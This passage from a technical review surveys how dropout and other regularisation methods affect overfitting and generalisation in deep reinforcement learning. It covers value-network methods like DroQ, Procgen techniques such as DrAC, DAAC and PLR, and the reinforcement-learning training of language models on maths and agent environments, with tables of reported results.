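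They then measured validation error, which is how far the value networks were from satisfying DQN's consistency rule on transitions held out from training. In fish-swim, where a simulated fish swims to a target, higher ratios increased this error. To compare it with other warning signs, they used each one to choose between ratios of 1, 3, 9 and 20. The table shows how the chosen ratio ranked by actual return, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Choosing at random would give an average rank of 2.5.

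| Measure used to choose the ratio | Fish-swim | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out transitions | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| Error on training transitions | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| Estimated value minus actual return | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| Estimated value of the policy's actions minus that of stored actions | 2.28 | 1.82 |

Validation error was clearly the best guide in fish-swim, but Li and colleagues had chosen that task because high ratios did the most damage there. Over all seven tasks, validation error led the next two measures by only about 0.1, with standard errors of about 0.05 on each figure. They also caution that a high validation error doesn't prove overfitting, because the targets change as the network learns.

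Li and colleagues' comparison of regularisation methods is less favourable to dropout than the DroQ experiments. They ranked seven methods on 13 simulated robot tasks, nine from the DeepMind Control Suite and four from Gym, which includes Ant and Humanoid. Layer normalisation alone had an average rank of 3.62, where lower is better. Adding dropout worsened this to 4.23 at a rate of 0.01 and 4.63 at 0.03. They describe the individual methods' ranks as statistically overlapping, but with standard errors of 0.11 and 0.14, the one-rank difference between layer normalisation alone and the higher dropout rate is hard to attribute to chance.

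The average also depends on the choice of tasks. DroQ did well on the Gym tasks and poorly on some of the others, while weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update, did the opposite. Li and colleagues were surprised that, on the Gym tasks, resetting the agent every 100,000 steps while keeping its replay buffer matched DroQ.

The method with the best average rank, 3.15, trains five agents with different regularisation on a shared buffer and usually acts with the one that has the lowest validation error. This removes the need to choose a regularisation method in advance, but it requires training five agents instead of one.

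### A larger comparison, without dropout

*Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared 64 versions of SAC on 14 tasks, with replay ratios of 2 and 16 and ten runs per setting. The versions combined three types of remedy: general network regularisation, methods to reduce overestimation, and methods that help a network keep learning, such as resets. The study didn't test dropout, so its results show how well the alternatives work but not how dropout compares with them.

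General methods mostly beat those designed for reinforcement learning. Layer normalisation, for example, reduced overestimation more than the methods built for that purpose. Nauman and colleagues also found that taking the lower of two value estimates often hurt an agent that already used network regularisation or resets. DroQ takes this minimum too, but their result doesn't show whether removing it would help an agent with dropout.

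No method worked best on every task. Layer normalisation was essential for making a simulated dog trot and run but did very poorly on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can amplify its input, did better there. In a small test with images instead of joint positions, adding layer normalisation raised the average score from 75 to 116 in one task and lowered it from 173 to 88 in another, with three runs each.

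Nauman and colleagues also measured overfitting, as the ratio of validation error to training error. The higher update-to-data ratio clearly increased overfitting. But the relationship between overfitting and the agent's return varied more between tasks than that of any other measure, and was positive in some and negative in others. This weakens the case for overfitting as the main cause of failure, though it doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues, who looked at the validation error itself.

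### What newer methods use instead

Recent work relies more on normalisation than on dropout. Mohamad and colleagues review methods that made batch normalisation work in value learning, where Hiraoka and colleagues had found it unstable. The stored actions come from old policies and the next actions from the current one, so the two sets have different statistics. CrossQ normalises the two sets together and removes the target network. In the 2024 paper that introduced it, CrossQ performed better than both DroQ and REDQ.

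CrossQ didn't benefit from higher update-to-data ratios, and a 2025 follow-up traced this to the growth of its weights. Batch normalisation cancels any overall scaling of the weights, so they can grow without changing the network's output. The larger they get, the less an update of a given size changes their direction. The follow-up fixed this by normalising the weights as well. *XQC* (2025) kept both kinds of normalisation and trained the value network to predict a distribution of returns instead of a single number. Mohamad and colleagues report that this further improved performance and robustness.

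Other methods restrict the network or change the updates. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) freezes the value network's random starting weights and trains only a small correction to each layer. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, a correction of rank 8 has 4,096 adjustable numbers instead of 65,536. *SLAC* (2025), which trains real robots, found layer normalisation and ensembles of value networks ineffective in its setting, but reducing the batch size from 256 to 64 transitions worked much better. Smaller batches make the updates noisier, so they regularise by adding noise, as dropout does.

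### Learning faster is not the same as generalising

Hiraoka and colleagues tested DroQ in the environments where it trained, with the same robot bodies, physics and rewards. The results show that DroQ needs fewer steps than SAC to learn to walk with a particular robot, but not how well the agent would walk with longer legs or on a different surface.

Held-out transitions can't be used to answer this question either. Li and colleagues collected theirs in the same environment as the training data, so a low validation error means only that the value network handles new experience of that environment well. A network that relied on the background to identify a level could still have a low error. Even complete experience of the training levels doesn't guarantee success on new ones, as Ghosh and colleagues showed with their garment-naming agent.

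Dropout in the value network might help with both kinds of overfitting, if the noise that stops the network from fitting errors in the buffer also makes it rely less on details specific to one level. Testing this would require training DroQ with and without dropout on a limited set of robot bodies or game levels, then comparing the agents on ones not used in training.

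## How dropout compares with other remedies

Korkmaz sorts methods for improving generalisation by what they change: the training algorithm, the rewards, the observations, the environment's dynamics or the policy. Dropout changes only the algorithm, so the agent still plays the same levels and sees the same images. The main alternatives alter the images, reorganise the network or choose which levels the agent plays.

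### Altering the observations

Covering parts of the screen with coloured rectangles helped agents in CoinRun. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) tested eight alterations, including cropping, rotating, recolouring and applying a random filter to the image.

Data augmentation can disrupt PPO in the same way as fresh dropout masks. The agent chooses an action $a$ after seeing the original image $s$. If PPO then computes the action's probability from an altered image $f(s)$, the probability ratio becomes $\pi_\theta(a \mid f(s)) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$, which can differ from 1 before any weights have changed.

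Their method, DrAC, keeps the original images in PPO's objective and uses the altered ones only in two penalties:

$$G_\pi = \text{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid f(s))\right], \qquad G_V = \left(V(s) - V(f(s))\right)^2.$$

The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If an agent with two actions jumps with probability 0.8 on the original image but 0.5 on a recoloured copy, the divergence $G_\pi$ is $0.8 \ln 1.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4$, or about 0.19. DrAC subtracts a tenth of each penalty from PPO's objective. It treats the output for the original image as the target, so training changes the output for the copy.

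The penalties matter most when an alteration changes the image a lot. In Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, agents trained on grey or randomly filtered images did much worse than ordinary PPO without the penalties, but as well or better with them.

The best image alteration varies between games and is hard to guess. Cropping worked best in about half of the Procgen games. Ninja and Jumper look similar, but recolouring worked best in Ninja and random filters in Jumper. Some alterations can teach the agent the wrong thing, such as flipping the image, which swaps left and right but leaves the agent's controls the same.

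Raileanu and colleagues therefore automated the choice with a rule developed for slot-machine problems. Before each update, their UCB-DrAC method picks the alteration $f$ with the highest value of

$$Q(f) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(f)}},$$

where $Q(f)$ is the agent's average return after its ten most recent updates with $f$, $N(f)$ is the number of times the method has picked $f$, and $t$ is the number of updates so far. The second term favours alterations it has rarely tried, and $c = 0.1$ sets how strongly. On a scale where PPO scores 100, UCB-DrAC scored 139.7 on unseen levels, while choosing alterations at random scored 103.4. Using the best alteration for each game scored 138.1, but the researchers had identified the best ones from test scores, whereas UCB-DrAC used only returns from training.

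### Random input layers, with dropout as a baseline

*Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) puts a single convolutional layer with random weights in front of the agent's network. New weights are drawn at every training iteration, which changes the image's colours and textures but leaves shapes and positions mostly recognisable. In 10% of cases the agent sees the original image. The method also penalises the network for producing different features for the original and altered images. At test time, the agent averages its action probabilities over ten random layers.

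They compared this with dropout and other methods by training PPO on a single CoinRun level for 100 million steps and then changing only the background. The table shows averages of three runs.

| Method | Success with unseen backgrounds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.6% | 4.5 |
| PPO with dropout | 25.3% | 12.0 |
| PPO with L2 regularisation | 34.1% | 5.4 |
| PPO with batch normalisation | 31.5% | 13.1 |
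| PPO with coloured rectangles | 41.9% | 5.5 |
| PPO with colour changes | 43.1% | 1.4 |
| PPO with a random layer | 76.7% | 1.3 |
| PPO with a random layer and the penalty | 78.1% | 3.5 |

The dropout agents reached the coin every time on the original background, so they had learned the level. Their scores on unseen backgrounds varied too much to show that dropout did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Lee and colleagues used the published CoinRun code, which reuses dropout masks, so their dropout probably did the same. If so, mismatched masks don't explain the result.

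The random layer also helped when agents trained on more levels. Lee and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels with half of the game's visual themes and tested them on levels with the other half. Agents with the random layer succeeded in 58.7% of levels, compared with 39.8% for agents trained with coloured rectangles. In a 3D maze, an agent with a random layer scored 358 after training with only one style of walls and floors. Ordinary PPO scored 55 after training with one style and 218 after training with 16.

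These tests suit the method because they mostly change the environment's appearance, which is what a random layer varies. Across all 16 Procgen games, the random layer and penalty scored 78.0 on unseen levels, worse than PPO's 100. For that comparison, Raileanu and colleagues used the settings recommended in the random-layer code, which had worked best in CoinRun, so other settings might have done better.

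### Separating the policy from the value function

Agents that learn from images usually use one network to output both the policy and the value estimate. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that sharing a network this way causes overfitting.

One example uses two levels of Ninja, a platform game. Their opening screens show the same situation against different backgrounds, and the agent should move right in both. A trained agent takes 24 steps to finish the first level and 50 to finish the second, and it earns 10 points at the end of each. With a discount factor of 0.999, the opening screens are worth 9.76 and 9.51 points. The network can predict both values accurately only by using the background, so learning accurate values encourages it to recognise individual levels. The policy uses the same features, so it can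 also come to depend on the backgrounds.

Raileanu and Fergus found signs of this in PPO agents. An agent trained on 200 levels predicted values that rose almost linearly over a Ninja level, which suggests that it had memorised the level's length. An agent trained on 10,000 levels didn't show this pattern. Agents trained on more levels also had larger value errors and higher test scores. This correlation is weaker evidence, because adding levels could cause both changes independently.

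Simply giving the policy and the value function separate networks doesn't work. The policy's own training signal is sparse and noisy, and without the value function's signal the policy network struggles to learn useful features from images. DAAC, Raileanu and Fergus's solution, trains the policy network to predict advantages as well. A separate value network supplies the targets $\hat{A}$, and the policy network minimises

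$$L_A(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(A_\theta(s,a) - \hat{A}\right)^2\right].$$

In the Ninja example, a wasted step loses 0.0098 points in the short level and 0.0095 in the long one. The advantage therefore depends much more on the action than on the level, so memorising backgrounds does little to help the network predict it.

An extended version, IDAAC, adds a second network that predicts which of two moments in an episode came first, using the policy network's features for each. Training penalises the policy network when the prediction moves away from 50–50, which discourages it from storing how much of a level remains.

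Raileanu and Fergus tested DAAC's design on four games, with five runs each. Scores on both training and unseen levels fell when the policy network predicted values instead of advantages, or when a single network handled everything. They acknowledge having no firm theoretical explanation for why predicting advantages improves generalisation.

### Larger networks and double descent

Larger networks generalised better in Procgen, although halving some layers helped in Amidar. One possible explanation is double descent, a pattern from supervised learning. As a network grows, its test error first falls, then rises as the network becomes just large enough to fit the training data exactly, then falls again. The same pattern can appear during training.

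In *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025) looked for double descent in agents trained with A2C on Frozen Lake, a small grid game. They compared five networks, the largest with three layers of 128 units, over 15 runs each. Networks with one or two layers of 64 units settled on nearly deterministic policies within 2,000 episodes, while the largest network's policy stayed random for much longer. In a network with three layers of 64 units, the policy's randomness fell, rose around episode 3,500, and then fell again.

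Veselý and colleagues interpret these curves as double descent, but they measured only the policy's entropy, not its score on unseen levels. A policy also becomes less random when it memorises one route, so falling entropy doesn't show that generalisation is improving. They describe their findings as preliminary and plan to test agents on procedurally generated levels.

In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025) used an agent's weights to predict how well it generalises. They trained 3,000 agents on 20 CoinRun levels each and tested every agent on 500 others. They then trained a separate network to predict the test scores from summary statistics of the agents' weights, such as the variance in each layer. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.57 in CoinRun and 0.89 in Minigrid, a simpler maze environment.

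Adding the predicted score to PPO's objective improved generalisation in both environments, with 30 agents per method. However, the comparison isn't quite even, because the predictor was trained on scores from hundreds of extra levels, which ordinary PPO didn't have. The new term also acts directly on the size and spread of the weights, much as L2 regularisation does, so L2 would have been a useful baseline, but the study included neither L2 nor dropout.

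### Choosing which levels to replay

Training levels are normally chosen at random. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), or PLR, instead favours levels from which the agent seems likely to learn most. A common measure of this is how far the agent's value estimates were from the returns it received the last time it played the level.

Before each episode, PLR decides whether to play a new level or repeat an old one. With a fixed training set, the probability of repeating equals the share of levels the agent has already seen, according to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023). If the agent has seen 50 of 200 levels, it repeats one of them a quarter of the time. It chooses which level $l$ to repeat with probability

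$$P(l) = (1-\rho)\,P_S(l) + \rho\,P_C(l).$$

$P_S$ gives more weight to levels with high learning scores, and $P_C$ gives more weight to levels the agent hasn't played for a long time. $P_C$ is needed because old scores become unreliable as the agent changes during training. If $\rho$ is 0.1, a level that the agent mastered long ago, with $P_S = 0.001$ and $P_C = 0.03$, is sampled with probability 0.0039, nearly four times its probability under $P_S$ alone.

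*Imagined Autocurricula* applied this method in 2025 to levels that a world model generates. Each entry in its replay list is a starting image and an episode length. Each entry's score counts only the errors where the outcome was better than the agent had predicted. The world model learned from a million steps per game, recorded from expert, half-trained and random agents on 200 levels.

After 5 million training steps, with three runs per game, this agent scored higher on unseen levels than one trained in the same world model with random starting images and episode lengths. The improvement ranged from 16% in CoinRun (6.20 against 5.36) to 41% in Jumper (5.78 against 4.11). The agent also beat six methods that learn directly from the recordings.

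The absolute scores were still low. The agent scored 2.91 in Heist, where Keshari's random agent scored 3.15 on unseen levels. Since the agent never trained in the real games, its results can't be compared directly with those of agents that did.

### Procgen scores under the same protocol

Raileanu and Fergus compared these methods on all 16 Procgen games. Each agent trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps, with ten runs per game. They divided each score by PPO's score on the same game and averaged the results. The medians come from Raileanu and colleagues' earlier comparison, which used the same protocol.

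| Method | What it changes | Training levels, mean | Unseen levels, mean | Unseen levels, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | – | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Random layer with penalty | observations | 87.6 | 78.0 | 91.6 |
| Information bottleneck with selective noise injection | noise in the network | 103.4 | 102.9 | 86.2 |
| Mixreg | observations | 104.2 | 114.6 | 105.9 |
| PLR | choice of levels | 106.7 | 128.3 | 107.1 |
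| UCB-DrAC | observations | 118.9 | 139.7 | 118.5 |
| PPG | policy and value training | 144.5 | 152.2 | – |
| DAAC | policy and value networks | 131.0 | 162.3 | – |
| IDAAC | policy and value networks | 132.2 | 163.7 | – |

Mixreg trains on blends of two observations, and PPG trains the policy and the value function in separate phases. PPO scores 100 in every column by definition, so subtracting a method's test score from its training score in this table does not give its generalisation gap. The difference between DAAC and IDAAC is too small to be meaningful because both have standard deviations of about 6 points.

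The means can also be misleading, because a single game can change them a lot. In BigFish, the information bottleneck more than doubled PPO's training score, from 8.9 to 19.1. Without that game, the bottleneck's average training score would be about 96 instead of 103.4. The lower medians suggest that much of the average improvement from several methods comes from a few games.

The table doesn't include dropout. The closest method is the information bottleneck, which also adds noise inside the network and barely improved on PPO. That comparison used settings chosen for CoinRun and included L2 regularisation and data augmentation, so it is weak evidence about dropout on its own. Mohamad and colleagues tested dropout on Procgen in 2026, but with 500 training levels and only six games, so their scores don't belong in this table.

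PPG's result suggests that an agent can generalise better simply by learning the games faster. PPG was designed to learn from less experience, and it had the highest training score and the third-highest test score. Dropout would be at a disadvantage in this comparison because it slows learning and every agent had the same 25 million steps.

Some of these methods work well together. Raileanu and colleagues report that combining PLR with UCB-DrAC raised test scores to 76% above PPO's. This is a larger gain than IDAAC's, though the two results come from separate papers. But in CoinRun, combining several kinds of regularisation helped only slightly.

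### Should regularisation go in the policy or the value network?

*Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* found, in experiments with simulated robots, that regularising the policy network helped most on harder tasks. Regularising only that network was typically better than regularising only the value network or both networks.

One reason may be that the policy's updates depend on accurate value estimates, so restricting the value network or adding noise to it can disturb the policy too. But the agents trained and played in the same environments, so this advice may not hold for unseen levels.

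On Procgen, applying DrAC's penalty only to the policy raised the test score to 126.6, and applying it only to the value function raised the score to 115.4. Applying it to both raised the score to 138.1. The value penalty trains the value function to give two pictures of the same situation the same value. Unlike dropout, this doesn't make the value estimates noisier.

DroQ uses dropout only in its value networks, to reduce errors in their estimates. Where to apply regularisation therefore seems to depend on the method and on what the agent is overfitting to.

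### What dropout can't tell the agent

Dropout stops a network from relying too heavily on particular units, but it provides no information about unseen levels. In the earlier example of an agent with two inputs, weighted by $w_1$ and $w_2$, the first input always equals the correct action $s$. The second also equals $s$ in the training level but equals $-s$ in some others, so training on that level, even with dropout, cannot show that only the first input is reliable.

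If dropout at rate $p$ acts on the two inputs, the average squared error in the training level is

$$s^2\left[(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\left(w_1^2 + w_2^2\right)\right].$$

The second term is smallest when the weights are equal, so at $p = 0.1$ the weights with the lowest training error are 0.47 and 0.47. The agent then relies partly on the misleading second input, and it outputs 0 in a level where that input is $-s$. Dropout favours these weights over 1 and 0, which work in every level but have about twice the training error (0.111 against 0.053 when $s = 1$).

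If half of the training levels have the second input reversed, the best weights become 0.9 and 0. The agent can learn from the new levels which input to ignore, which it could not learn from dropout at any rate. Data augmentation can have a similar effect when the experimenter knows that a feature, such as background colour, is irrelevant and varies it during training.

This explanation fits the experiment with a single CoinRun level, where dropout didn't help and nothing in the training data showed that the background was irrelevant. It can also explain why dropout helped with 500 levels. An agent trained on that many levels has evidence about which features matter across them, and noise may make it harder to memorise the details of each one. The tissue-image task, where dropout with rectification helped, also had many training environments (2,048).

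The Atari results fit this pattern less well. Dropout combined with L2 regularization helped agents trained on only one mode of Freeway play in an unfamiliar mode, though the improvement may have come from L2. Rectified dropout helped even in games where the agent trained and played in the same environment.

DAAC and PLR generalise better than PPO while training on the same 200 levels, so a method can help without providing new information about unseen levels. DAAC removes a specific incentive to memorise the training levels, and PLR changes how much time the agent spends on each. Dropout is less targeted, because it disrupts useful features as well as those that identify a level.

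Training agents with and without dropout on 1, 200, 500 and 10,000 levels of the same game would test this explanation. If it is right, dropout should help little with one level, because the agent can't learn what to ignore from a single level, and little with 10,000, because there is hardly any overfitting left to prevent.

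## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A game agent usually starts with random weights, so it learned everything it can do in a new level from its training levels. A language model starts with what it learned from predicting text, and it may already solve many test tasks before reinforcement learning begins. Its environment is usually a set of tasks with a program that checks the answers, such as maths problems with known solutions, or a simulation in which it uses tools, such as an online shop. Each task corresponds to a level in a game. The observation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one.

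A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipped ratio but needs no value function. The model writes several answers to the same task, and GRPO compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight answers are right and each right answer gets a reward of 1, the right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones $-0.58$. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

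The gap between training and test scores says less about a pretrained model, because a good test score may come from pretraining. A more useful figure is the change in the test score during reinforcement learning:

$$\Delta = J(\pi_{\text{after}}, C_{\text{test}}) - J(\pi_{\text{before}}, C_{\text{test}}).$$

Reinforcement learning can make a language model worse at tasks it could already do. An untrained game agent faces less of this risk because it has little skill on unseen levels to begin with.

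The distance between the test tasks and the training tasks also matters. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) trains a model in one simulated workplace, then tests it both on 150 of the workplace's 1,150 tasks, which are held out from training, and on more distant tasks from outside benchmarks.

### Changed rules and changed pictures

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce expert answers. They used SFT to train Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on each task. They then continued training from that checkpoint with either PPO or more SFT, using equal amounts of computation.

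In the first task, the model sees four playing cards and has to combine their values into an expression that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In the second task, the model follows directions through a city. It was trained with compass directions ("north") and tested with relative ones ("left"). Chu and colleagues also changed the pictures while keeping the rules, by switching from black suits to red ones and from New York to routes in nine cities.

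| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation by text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation by images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation by images, nine cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

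Fine-tuning lowered the score in every test and reinforcement learning raised it, but some of the gains are less impressive than they look. The test in nine cities has only 18 routes, so 77.8% is 14 of them. The two rows with new directions count single steps rather than whole routes, and with images and new directions, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes.

The paper's title also overstates its findings, because the result depends on the model that reinforcement learning starts from. Without any fine-tuning, the model rambled and its output contained nothing the checker could reward, so training failed. When training started from a checkpoint that further fine-tuning had badly overfitted, reinforcement learning could not correct the overfitting, and the model kept applying the old rule.

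Reinforcement learning also carried over better to the new card values when the model was allowed more attempts. After a wrong equation, the checker reports the error and the model can try again. Training with up to ten attempts raised the score under the new values by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 points for a single attempt. Part of what carried over may therefore be skill at correcting rejected answers. Fine-tuning on examples that included mistakes and the checker's messages did not produce the same benefit.

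*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the explanation in the training data rather than the algorithm. It cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on another model's answers matched or beat reinforcement learning in some settings.

### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found that training on one maths problem can be useful, which would be surprising if the number of levels limits what an agent can learn. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, on one algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and eight answers to each copy.

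The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the average over six maths benchmarks including MATH500.

| Training | MATH500 | Six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| None, with the sail problem and a solution in the prompt | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Entropy bonus only, 20 steps | 63.4 | 25.0 |
| Sail problem, reward for a readable answer | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Sail problem, reward for a correct answer | 72.8 | 35.0 |
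| 1,209 problems, reward for a correct answer | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Rewarding the model for any answer the checker could read, right or wrong, produced 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained on MATH500, so most of the improvement required no information about which answers were correct. Before training, only about 60% of the model's MATH500 answers contained the box from which the checker reads the result, and about 40% ended in repetition, so the model's score understated its mathematical ability.

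Rewarding correct answers added 7.4 points beyond the gain from formatting, and the choice of problem also mattered. When Wang and colleagues kept only the hardest step of the sail problem, a cube root, the six-benchmark average fell from 35.0 to 30.0. Wrong labels also did harm. MATH500 accuracy peaked at 57.0 when the label was 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gave, and at 64.4 when the label was an absurd answer it never gave.

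The model eventually overfit. Before step 100 it was already solving the sail problem almost every time, yet its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million answers, its solutions to the sail problem had turned into multilingual gibberish with the correct working mixed in. Its answers to test problems stayed readable, and MATH500 accuracy was still 74% at step 1,860. Game agents that memorise their training levels usually play poorly on other levels, but the damage here was mostly limited to the one memorised problem, at least for as long as the experiment ran.

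Learning could continue after step 100 because the entropy bonus kept the answers varied and caused an occasional mistake. If one answer in eight is wrong, its advantage is $-2.65$, which is a strong signal. When Wang and colleagues added the parts of the training loss one at a time, weight decay had no significant effect, while the entropy bonus added 4.0 points on MATH500. CoinRun agents also gained more from random behaviour than from L2 regularisation, although both helped.

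The gain from training on one problem depends heavily on the pretrained model. Training on the same sail problem raised the six-benchmark average of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by only 1.5 points, from 17.5 to 19.0, and training on 1,209 problems raised it by 2.3. A model that had already learned from a stronger model to write long solutions gained 6.9 points but began to get worse after about 100 steps. Wang and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint by its average on the six test benchmarks, which somewhat inflates all the trained scores.

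A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that training on a single maths problem can also improve a model's answers in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem designed to combine several subjects works better. One problem can't contain much physics, chemistry and biology, so most of that knowledge must have been in the model beforehand.

### Generated tasks

Generators can produce endless tasks for language models, as they produce levels for games. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators, each with a checker and adjustable difficulty, for subjects from algebra to logic puzzles. *RLVE* (2025) provides 400 such environments.

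Stojanovski and colleagues argue that generating endless new problems removes the worry about memorisation. It does stop a model from memorising particular answers, but the model can still learn a method that works only on problems from one generator. Testing it on the same kind of problem with new numbers won't reveal this, so their more informative tests use whole kinds of task that were left out of training.

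Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on several tasks from one subject and tested on another task from the same subject. Its accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra and from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic. In cognition puzzles it rose from 40.3% to 42.3%, which is one more problem solved in a test of 50.

Transfer between subjects was often larger. Training on algorithmic tasks raised algebra scores from 23.8% to 52.9% and geometry scores from 0.8% to 23.2%. A few scores fell slightly. Accuracy on ARC, a set of pattern puzzles, dropped about two points after training on either algebra or games.

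The model could have made its large gains in unrelated subjects by learning general reasoning or by learning to present its answers properly. The training reward included a bonus for format, which partly explains why rewards jumped early in training. A run with only the format bonus, like the one Wang and colleagues did, would distinguish between the two explanations.

The results on outside benchmarks again depended on the model. Training on generated maths tasks raised Qwen's score on the full MATH test from 48.5 to 58.2, but raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's only from 45.1 to 46.2. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, both models gained 0.5 points, less than the standard error.

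### From one environment to another

Studies from 2026 train language models to act in one simulation and test them in others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used five simulations: an online shop (WebShop), a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The table shows how many points the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model changed after training with GRPO.

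| Training environment | Change there | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Averaged over the five environments, the model gained 41 points in the one where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. Five of the 20 scores in other environments fell. The model improved much more on new tasks in a familiar environment. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

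The largest drop came after training in BabyAI, which lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model learned to depend on this list. If so, it overfitted in the same way as the Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle. Removing the list from some BabyAI episodes during training would test this explanation.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got worse results with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the model in one of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban) or a simulated laboratory (SciWorld). They ran each experiment with three seeds. The model's ALFWorld score fell from 25.8 to 10.8 after training in WebShop. In a second set of experiments, which began with supervised fine-tuning on three of the environments, all 12 scores outside the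 training environment fell.

The two studies report opposite results even for the same pair of environments. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, training in ALFWorld raised the 7-billion-weight model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 34.3, whereas Liu and colleagues' model got worse at WebShop. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues had first trained their model briefly in WebShop, because it could barely shop otherwise, and it then lost some of this newly learned skill. The studies also used different pretrained models.

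A lower score in another environment can mean overfitting, where the model acts in a kitchen as if it were in a shop, or forgetting, where training has overwritten what it learned about kitchens. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment suggests that forgetting plays a part. Training in Sokoban cut the WebShop score by 56% without the extra fine-tuning, and by 11% with fine-tuning that included WebShop. The effect reversed for Sokoban, which the fine-tuning left out. WebShop training barely changed the Sokoban score without the fine-tuning (+2.4%) but cut it by 36% with it. Earlier exposure to an environment can therefore look like good generalisation. Retraining briefly in the old environment would help distinguish forgetting from overfitting, since a skill that returns within a few steps was probably still there.

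Data augmentation helped here too. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the observations in half the training episodes, such as a monitor in the kitchen showing a shopping page. For the fine-tuned model trained in WebShop, this raised the ALFWorld score from 17.0 to 25.8, above the 21.9 it had before reinforcement learning. The Sokoban and SciWorld scores also rose but stayed below their starting levels. In the experiments without the extra fine-tuning, the added text slightly lowered Sokoban scores.

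Other remedies change what the model learns or how many environments it trains in. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) also trains the model to predict how the environment will respond. Adding this to GRPO training in ALFWorld raised success on unseen ALFWorld tasks from 66.7% to 76.3% and in WebShop from 5.7% to 10.8%. Xi and colleagues found that training in several environments, mixed together or one after another, gave good scores in all of them with little forgetting.

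### Network dropout and mismatched probabilities

None of these comparisons trains the same language model with and without network dropout, so they can't show whether it would reduce overfitting to a set of tasks. They also don't show how widely developers use it. In the closest experiment, by Hausknecht and Wagener, consistent dropout kept a small GPT stable while it learned to control a simulated robot, but that network had no pretrained knowledge of language to preserve.

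Language-model training already has a fault that resembles mismatched dropout masks. Developers often use one program to generate answers quickly and another to update the weights. Both programs hold the same weights but may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the training program gives it 0.52, PPO's ratio starts at 1.04 instead of 1, which is well within the clipping range. The errors accumulate over a whole answer. If the training program's probability is 0.1% higher for each of 1,000 tokens, it gives the answer 2.7 times the probability that the generating program does. The training program can recompute the old probabilities itself, which sets the ratio back to 1, but the answers still came from a different policy.

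Rounding can noticeably affect a model's score. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before any training, scored 36.0 on MATH500 with its weights stored at 16-bit precision and 39.6 at 32-bit. They compared saved copies of the model, so the difference doesn't measure the mismatch between the generating program and the training program.

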